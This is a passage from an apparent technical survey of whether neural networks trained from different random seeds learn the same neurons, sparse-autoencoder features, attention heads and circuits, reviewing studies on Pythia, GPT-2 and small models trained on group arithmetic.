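Because of the logarithm, cleaning up an already clean feature helps less and less. The best allocation isolates features only down to a cut-off rank r₀, with s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1. The number of neurons this requires grows as r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, quadrupling the neurons only doubles the number of isolated features. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

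Shared neurons also became more selective as networks grew, as the model implies they should. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly included items) of 0.98. A comparable neuron that was not shared scored 0.09. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) likewise found that more selective neurons had better counterparts in every comparison among four image models, though the pattern was weaker in language models.

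The allocation model assumes that the networks share one ranked list of features. It explains why only some shared features get their own neurons, but not why the networks share features.

### Why single neurons match at all

If any rotation of a layer worked equally well, we would have no reason to expect individual neurons to match across seeds. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated the first layer's sums before applying the nonlinear function, froze the layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same with the next layer, and so on. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had never been trained.

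Researchers call the neuron axes privileged because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But the experiment only shows that the learned axes work better than random ones. There could still be many good sets of axes, and different seeds could lead to different sets.

Brown and colleagues' other results support this. After the best reordering, the correlation between neurons in different runs stayed almost constant even when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. When they copied two early blocks from one network into another and trained only the rest from scratch, the later neurons matched much better. The axes a layer ends up with therefore seem to depend partly on the layers before it.

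*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of networks with different architectures and training data align better than chance. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' findings because the two use different baselines. Trained networks can match better along their own axes than along rotated ones and still match less well than untrained networks do. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem on when axes must align covers the narrower case where the task is hard and the networks have little spare capacity.

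Image classifiers seem to show more agreement than language models. Privileged axes cannot explain this difference, because GPT-2's MLP neurons also have a nonlinear function of their own. A more likely reason is that a small patch of pixels probably has few useful patterns, so two runs with 96 first-layer filters each will often learn the same ones. Networks trained on natural images usually learn oriented edge filters and detectors for blobs of colour in their first layers. Li and colleagues found matching clusters of both, including neurons for diagonal edges at 45 and 135 degrees. The nearest counterparts in GPT-2 are single-word neurons, but there are tens of thousands of tokens they could respond to.

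The gap is also smaller than it looks from the main numbers. Li and colleagues did not subtract a baseline, and even by their looser standard, only 8% of the neurons in the fourth layer had a match. Much of the image models' advantage seems to come from their early layers.

### Are the representations simply different?

Some researchers think the same evidence shows that networks mostly don't converge. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could approximate each other through weighted sums. It found very few small groups of this kind, even near the input or the output, and attributed the overall similarity near the output to the shared task. This is a stronger negative result than failing to match single neurons, because it also covers small groups. It conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that a few neurons suffice for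 such approximations in early layers, though the disagreement may come partly from differences in architecture and permitted error.

In *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) cited Li and colleagues' work as evidence that networks trained from different seeds have largely different representations, and argued that classification accuracy cannot determine a unique representation. Their proof applies a nonlinear increasing function to a network's outputs. The largest output stays the largest, so every image keeps the same label. A second network that produced those transformed outputs would have the same accuracy, but no linear map would relate its last hidden layer to the first network's.

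The proof is about accuracy, but training usually optimises an objective that depends on the probability the network assigns to each class, not just on which class ranks highest. Suppose a network's outputs for two classes are 2 and 1. Cubing them gives 8 and 1, so the first class still ranks highest, but its probability rises from 73% to 99.9%. The two networks would therefore score differently on the usual objective. Even if a second solution exists, training may not be likely to reach it, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for networks that share an architecture and differ only in their starting weights.

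For that case they trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and measured how much of the variance in one network's last hidden layer a linear map from the other could explain. The average for each architecture was between 63.4% and 87.5% on a task with ten classes, and between 53.6% and 65.9% on one with a hundred. They count anything short of a perfect linear relation as a different representation, so these results confirm non-uniqueness, but they also show a lot of agreement. On the ten-class task, a pair deliberately trained to be non-linearly related reached only 51.2%, lower than the average for any architecture trained normally. Ordinary training thus seems to produce more similar representations than accuracy on the task requires.

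## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in every run?

Most neurons in a language model have no close match in another run, but this may only mean that neurons are the wrong thing to compare, since one neuron often responds to several features. Researchers therefore try to extract the features as directions in activation space and compare those. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. But SAEs have random seeds too, and two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds often learn noticeably different dictionaries.

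### How an SAE works

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: curves along the direction (1, 0), fur along (0, 1) and wheels along (0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to wheels, so neither has a single meaning. If the activations are (2, 2), the input could contain 2 units of curves and 2 of fur, or 2.83 units of wheels. Both readings fit the activations exactly. SAEs assume that inputs usually contain only a few of the possible features, which makes the second reading more likely.

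An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations h into a code z with one entry per dictionary direction, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ makes most entries of the code zero and the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, so ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. A latent is an entry of the code together with its encoder row and decoder column. A dictionary for activations with 768 entries might have 16,384 latents.

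The original kind of SAE uses a ReLU for σ and minimises this loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the code, and a larger α makes the code sparser. In the example, the penalty is 2.83α for the wheels reading and 4α for the curves-and-fur reading, so the loss favours wheels. Training keeps every decoder column at length 1. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns, without changing the reconstruction.

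The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how much of a feature is present. If only the wheels latent is active, the loss is (2.83 − z)² + αz, which is lowest at z = 2.83 − α/2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of the code. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

### Two seeds and two experiments

Researchers can use two kinds of test to see whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features recur. They can train two SAEs on the same model with different SAE seeds, in which case any disagreement comes from training the SAEs. They can also compare two models trained from different seeds. If each model has its own SAE, a disagreement could come from the models, the SAEs or both.

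The first experiment provides a baseline for the second. Suppose two SAEs trained on the same model share 40% of their latents, and two SAEs trained on different models also share 40%. Then the 40% overlap between models would not be evidence that the models have different features.

### One model, different SAE seeds

Reordering an SAE's latents, like reordering neurons, doesn't change its output, so researchers have to match latents between runs before comparing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only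 if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained from different random seeds on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents, even though they saw the same data in the same order. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, an average of 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell which texts activated it with 86.5% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in another SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded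 to fragments of words. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another run would include.

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs shared more of their latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even with similar sparsity. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

### What the percentage depends on

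Other recent studies give very different figures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For the average latent in one SAE, about 75% of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same threshold on three SAEs for Pythia-70m, and 64% of the latents had a match in both of the others. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found match rates of only 1.1% to 3.9% between SAE seeds. That range includes models with some weights pruned (deleted), but the rate for the unpruned Gemma 3 1B was also low, at 2.7%.

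| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Requirement for a match | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion | any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 1 billion | any decoder cosine of at least 0.7, in both other runs | 64% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9,216 | 1.5 million | each is the other's nearest decoder direction, cosine at least 0.7 | 2.7% |

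Letting several latents share a partner makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same result when they allowed it, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that matching with and without shared partners selected nearly identical sets of latents.

The threshold matters much more. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so few pairs reach 0.7 by chance. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of their dictionaries at random, no pair did. But the threshold may also exclude many latents that have a partial counterpart.

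Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* how much this can change the result for a single pair of SAEs. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens.

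| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Both cosines also at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

With 5 million tokens, the overlap is 67% without the threshold and 2% with it. Without the threshold, the rule can match unrelated latents. In another pair of SAEs, it matched a latent for medical terms such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code.

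The very low match rates in the pruning study are probably due more to the amount of training data than to the matching rule. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on more than 5,000 times as many. Borobia and colleagues chose mutual nearest neighbours as their most conservative measure, but it isn't clearly stricter than Paulo and Belrose's rule because it doesn't use the encoder.

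With so little data, the starting weights can also create agreement between SAEs. Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a model before and after pruning. When they removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 52% to 67% of the latents still had a match, depending on the pruning method. Far fewer matched when the SAE seed changed instead. The study used seed 0 as its reference for the pruning comparisons, so the likely explanation is that both SAEs started from the same random weights and many latents did not move far. This could also explain the study's most surprising finding, that rarely active latents survived pruning best. In one comparison, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. In a TopK SAE, a latent that rarely activates gets few updates, so it may have stayed near its starting point.

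The same problem may affect the data study. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, such as 2782. This would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had the same starting weights. Their results are good evidence that data matters, but they don't measure the effect of changing the seed. Paulo and Belrose report a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs. Its developers told them that every SAE started from the same seed, so an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

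Agreement also depends on k, the number of latents that may be active at once. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents never activated, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share that almost never reappeared fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M.

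Training on more data makes SAE features more consistent across runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data approach the same dictionary if the objective has only one best dictionary, up to reordering, and training finds it. The plateau suggests that at least one of these conditions fails for some latents.

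Three of the studies, by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, also gave every SAE the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights varied. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so seeds that also changed the data order could produce less agreement.

### Which latents recur?

Counting latents gives each one equal weight, although some matter much more than others. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Their automatic descriptions were also more often about spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. A typical unstable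 latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to phrases expressing purpose, such as "so as to".

The researchers then removed latents from the code to see how much they mattered. To allow for the difference in frequency, they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Two SAEs can therefore have most of what matters for reconstruction in common even when a large share of their latents differ.

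Unstable latents may also have more in common than one-to-one matching can detect. They may span nearly the same subspace in every run but point in different directions within it, as small groups of neurons did in Li and colleagues' image classifiers. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in their SAEs, where the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among another run's.

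They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance. The data was built from these 20 features, so an SAE's failure to find the same latents twice does not prove that there are no definite features to find.

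In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents span far more than a plane, about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions by the paper's measure. Equally large sets of stable latents span about 620. A random 480-dimensional subspace would contain on average 62.5% of any direction's squared length, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

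Lim and colleagues looked for signs of a latent's stability that can be measured in a single SAE. The best was crowding, which they define as the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Stable latents tended to be more crowded. The researchers had expected isolated directions to recur most, because every run would have to find them, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. When they compared a random stable latent with a random unstable one, the stable latent was more crowded about 82% of the time, but more frequently active only 61% of the time.

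A latent in a crowded region could have matched a neighbour of its true counterpart by accident. To check this, the researchers compared when the matched latents were active. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches there seem to be real.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the plane explanation. In the artificial data, the unstable directions were the twenty crowded into one plane, but in Pythia-70m the isolated latents were less stable. Instability can arise when different runs learn different directions within the same subspace, but this may not be the main cause in real models.

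### Different model seeds

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features from different language models. Ghosh and colleagues note that it found the spaces these features span to be similar across models, and Lim and colleagues add that this was especially so in the middle layers. This is evidence that the overall geometry is similar, but it doesn't show that individual latents match.

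McCann asked whether an SAE trained on one run would work on another run of the same model. He measured this by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. He used nine runs of Pythia-70m and five runs of a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. For each pair of runs, he used the Procrustes method to fit one rotation from a single batch of activations.

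| Model | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The ranges cover different positions in the network. Without the rotation, the SAE often reconstructed the other run's activations less accurately than their mean would. This is only weak evidence that the two runs have different features, because the residual stream has no preferred axes and each run can settle on different ones. An SAE can also fail on another checkpoint from the same training run. When McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run, the explained variance was −0.86 before a rotation and 0.73 after it.

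The success after rotation also does not show that the same latents respond to the same inputs. On the toy model, the SAE reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same averages and covariances as the real activations. A high score may therefore mean only that the rotation has lined up the directions of high and low variance.

A more direct test compares each latent's activations on the two runs token by token. For Pythia-70m, the average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of the latents had a correlation above 0.5. These correlations are evidence that the two models share structure, but they are well below what we would see if the dictionary worked equally well in both. The SAE may account for some of the gap, since a small error in the rotation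 can move an activation across the ReLU's threshold and switch a latent on or off.

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run. Before any rotation, at least 99% of the decoder directions in the middle layers had a counterpart in another run's SAE with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. He takes this to mean that the decoder directions match across runs while the encoders read from rotated axes.

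But if the activations of two runs differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions that reconstruct them should differ by that rotation too, and Lim and colleagues' control suggests that hardly any of them would then match. McCann's SAEs may all have started from the same random decoder and moved little from it, which is plausible because the activations he used came from only about 65,000 tokens of text. In that case, the 99% would reflect the shared SAE seed and not a similarity between the models.

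McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation. His results support only the more limited claim that the runs have similar geometry after rotation and that some of their latents respond to the same tokens. A better test of the full claim would be to train SAEs with different seeds on two models, rotate one dictionary into the other model's axes, and compare the match rate with that of two SAEs trained on the same model.

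### Does the instability come from the model or the tool?

When two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features, the immediate cause must be the SAEs, since the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different sets of features.

But the model also affects how much SAEs from different runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Something about training GPT-2 therefore makes its SAEs agree more, and a latent that is easy to describe won't necessarily recur in another run.

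Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model really uses. The missing interpretable latents are good evidence that a single SAE's list is incomplete, but they aren't evidence against the existence of a correct list, since SAEs also disagreed about part of the correct list for the artificial data.

Stable latents can still be wrong, because a biased method can make the same mistake in every run. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, a ReLU SAE had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained only 83% of the variance. A TopK SAE with about as many active latents explained 89%, and 52% of its latents were stable.

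Researchers can reduce the disagreement caused by the SAEs themselves by combining several of them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Comparing such dictionaries across model seeds would test the models more fairly than comparing one SAE from each model.

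## Do networks that differ only in seed compute in the same way?

Two networks with the same features could still compute with them differently. The clearest answers come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where researchers can work out the whole method. Those networks use one general method, with settings that vary from seed to seed. In language models, researchers can so far compare only parts of the computation, and some parts match much more closely across seeds than others.

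### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In addition modulo 113, sums wrap round to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 = 17. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, describes the method that a one-layer transformer learns for this kind of task. It treats numbers as angles:

1. Pick a frequency k, and turn each number a into an angle of ka/113 of a full turn. Store the angle as its cosine and sine.
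2. Add the two angles. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, with a similar rule for sines, this only takes products of the stored values.
3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and c's own angle. The score is 1 if they match.

When k = 5, the number 50 becomes 250/113 of a turn, which is two full turns plus 24/113 of a turn. The number 80 becomes three full turns plus 61/113. Without the full turns, these add up to 85/113 of a turn. That is also the angle for 17, since 5 × 17 = 85, so the answer 17 scores 1.

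One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer, 17, scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answers. At k = 5, the number 62 has an angle of 84/113 of a turn and scores 0.998, against 1 for 17. A second frequency helps because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. At k = 1, 62 and 17 are 45/113 of a turn apart, so 62 scores −0.80. The two scores add up to 2 for 17 and only 0.20 for 62. The best wrong answers are now 16 and 18, at 1.96, so the right answer's lead has grown from 0.0015 to 0.04, and each further frequency widens it.

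There are 56 frequencies to choose from, because k and 113 − k give mirror-image angles. If a run uses five of them, 3,819,816 sets are possible. The task doesn't favour any one frequency, since relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. If training picked every set equally often, two runs would almost never have the same five, and about 61% of pairs would have no frequency in common.

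Similarity scores can fail to show that two networks follow the same three steps. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 113 numbers, so if the networks have no frequency in common, their CKA is zero and a linear map from one network's representation of the numbers cannot predict anything about the other's.

### Other groups, and an unsolved problem

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them. Another is the six ways to reorder three objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. For groups like this one, Chughtai and colleagues' networks used the same method with matrices in place of angles. Each element has a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and outputs the element whose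 matrix matches the product.

Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a representation, a different use of the word from a layer's activations. Representations that cannot be split into smaller ones are called irreducible. For the clock, these correspond to rotations at the different frequencies. Every finite group has a limited number of them, because the squares of their sizes must add up to the number of elements in the group. The group of six reorderings has three, with sizes 1, 1 and 2, since 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. One of the two smallest assigns the number 1 to every reordering, so it cannot be used to tell answers apart. The other shows only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The 2 × 2 matrices distinguish all six reorderings.

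The options therefore differ in usefulness here, unlike clock frequencies. Larger groups still leave a real choice. The group of 120 reorderings of five objects has seven irreducible representations, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In Chughtai and colleagues' experiments, the selection of these building blocks that networks learned, and the order in which they learned them, varied from seed to seed.

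Nobody can yet predict which set of irreducible representations a network will learn, so researchers have to train it to find out. Levine poses this as an open problem. Given the group, the width of a network with one hidden layer, the distribution of its starting weights and the strength of weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero during training), what is the probability that training ends with each possible set? A solution would show how much variation to expect between seeds, and whether some sets are much more likely than others.

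Whether these networks compute in the same way depends on how detailed the description is. They all turn their inputs into matrices and multiply them, but the list of matrices differs between networks. Researchers have no such list for language models, so they compare attention heads and small circuits instead.

### Which attention heads recur?

For each token in a text, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and gathers information from them in those proportions. These weights form a table with one row and one column per token. Two networks that read the same text produce tables with the same rows and columns, so researchers can compare the tables without first aligning the networks' neurons.

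Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to compare more than 1,200 language models in 26 configurations. The models had 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. For most configurations, the researchers trained 50 models that differed only in their seed, but for the largest they trained only five. They then scored each head in one model as follows:

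1. Compute the cosine similarity between its attention table and that of every head in the same layer of another model, averaged over a set of prompts.
2. Keep the best match.
3. Average the best matches over all the other models.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing matches across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched best with a head at a similar depth, though the best match for middle-layer heads was more often in a neighbouring layer.

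The formula for these scores doesn't subtract a chance baseline, so two heads that do different things can still score above zero. Suppose one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one. At the first token, both must put all their attention on that token, since nothing comes before it. This overlap gives their attention tables a cosine similarity of 1/n for a prompt of n tokens, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may instead occur because this automatic overlap counts for less in longer prompts.

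The high scores in early and late layers may also partly reflect duplication, since heads there resembled others in the same layer, while middle-layer heads were more distinctive. If a layer has eight nearly identical heads, all eight will have a good match in any model with even one head of that kind in that layer, whereas a distinctive head has only one possible counterpart.

Training with weight decay made the heads more stable. The researchers trained matching sets of models with the optimiser Adam and with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from the main update. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers, but raised it only slightly in shallow models with MLP layers. It typically made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text. So how much seeds agree depends partly on a training setting that has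 little effect on performance.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This fits the idea that different heads can add up to similar representations. But they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the scores are not on the same scale.

The unstable heads seem to be important. The researchers removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer, though the correlations within individual layers were small and noisy.

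### When a head forms, and where

Networks trained from different seeds differ partly in where an attention head is located. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways two mechanisms can correspond. They may do the same job, develop at the same time, occupy similar positions or connect to other parts in the same way. He tested timing and position on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

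For each head, he averaged the share of attention on the preceding token across sentences from ten English stories. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 checkpoints. In nearly every run, strong previous-token attention appeared about 1,000 steps (roughly 2 billion tokens) into the 143,000 steps of training. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak.

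The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like a neuron's, but a change of layer is a real difference because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Even so, it may have little effect on how the network computes. In an induction circuit, for instance, a previous-token head supplies information to a later head, and it could do so from any layer before that head's.

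The developmental curves of two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but the average for runs of different sizes was also high, at 0.95. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Following only the highest-scoring head also hides differences in how many such heads a model has. Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

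### How many heads carry the answer?

A more direct test is to replace the outputs of some heads and see whether the model's answer changes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right continuation becomes "John".

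The researchers ran a model on both versions, took the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token of the second version, and inserted them into the run on the first. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred "John". They defined circuit size as the fewest heads whose swap succeeded on more than a given share of prompt pairs, such as 90%.

They used OpenAI's original GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in seed. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, in case a smaller circuit included heads outside the 14.

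| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Original GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |

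The most striking difference is between the original GPT-2 small and the other five models. Those five come from a separate project with its own training recipe, and they scale their attention scores differently, so this difference isn't evidence about seeds.

The five models have circuits of the same size at the 90% threshold but not at 95%, so equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal circuit size. But the threshold exaggerates the difference. The models' best pairs of heads succeed on between 90.5% and 97.5% of prompts, and a model needs a third head whenever its best pair falls below the threshold. At 98%, all five models would need three heads.

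Circuit size can also change within one run. For seed 21, He and colleagues repeated the test at earlier checkpoints. Over the second half of training, the best pair's success rate fell from 95.8% to 93.7%, then rose to 96.3%. The circuit size at the 95% threshold therefore went from two to three and back to two, while task accuracy stayed at 98.5% or above.

The locations of the heads are more alike than the sizes suggest. In each of the five models, exactly one pair out of 10,296 passed the 90% threshold, and it always consisted of a head in layer 8 (counting from zero) and a head in layer 9 or 10. Only about one in six pairs includes a head from layer 8, so it is unlikely that all five did by chance. The head numbers within the layers differed, as expected. The swap affected only the last token, however, so the test doesn't show whether the models also process the earlier tokens in the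 same way.

He and colleagues found more variation in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All 30 learned to track perfectly whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. At the 90% threshold, ten networks needed two of their six hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. This is clear evidence that the networks spread the answer over different numbers of units, but not that they use different algorithms, because one algorithm can store its result in two units or in four.

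They also cite evidence that networks trained alike can learn different algorithms, including *The Clock and the Pizza* by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023). That paper is about modular addition, so even for that task, the angle method may not be the only one networks learn.

### When two circuits are one mechanism

A circuit may include any of thousands of connections between heads and MLP layers, so most circuit studies search for a subset because they cannot test every one. A common method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the model's output.

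The search can give different results for the same model. Suppose heads A and B pass on the same information, and either is enough. Removing A does no harm, so the search drops it. Removing B would now ruin the output, so the search keeps it. With slightly different prompts, removing A might do just enough damage for the search to keep it and drop B instead. The two circuits contain different heads, even though both come from one model with one mechanism that includes a redundant head. If they had come from models trained with different seeds, this difference could easily be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

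Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model must continue with D. They built prompts from five groups of tokens, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed group as a control. They ran ACDC three times per group on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

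The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and so did repeated circuits for the same group. To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers made several checks:

- They ran each circuit on prompts from the other groups. Connections that the search had found for only one group improved performance on the others too.
- They kept only the connections shared by most groups. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
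- They swapped internal activations between prompts with rare and common tokens, and found them interchangeable.

A check that finds no difference might be insensitive, so they also trained small transformers on an artificial task with one rule that required copying from the prompt and another that required a memorised answer. Removing components from six of these models confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts. The same procedure then found differences in both the circuits and what they did. For the original task, the transfer test could still miss accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

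The way researchers score a circuit can also hide how incomplete it is. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component the search selected, including connections the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

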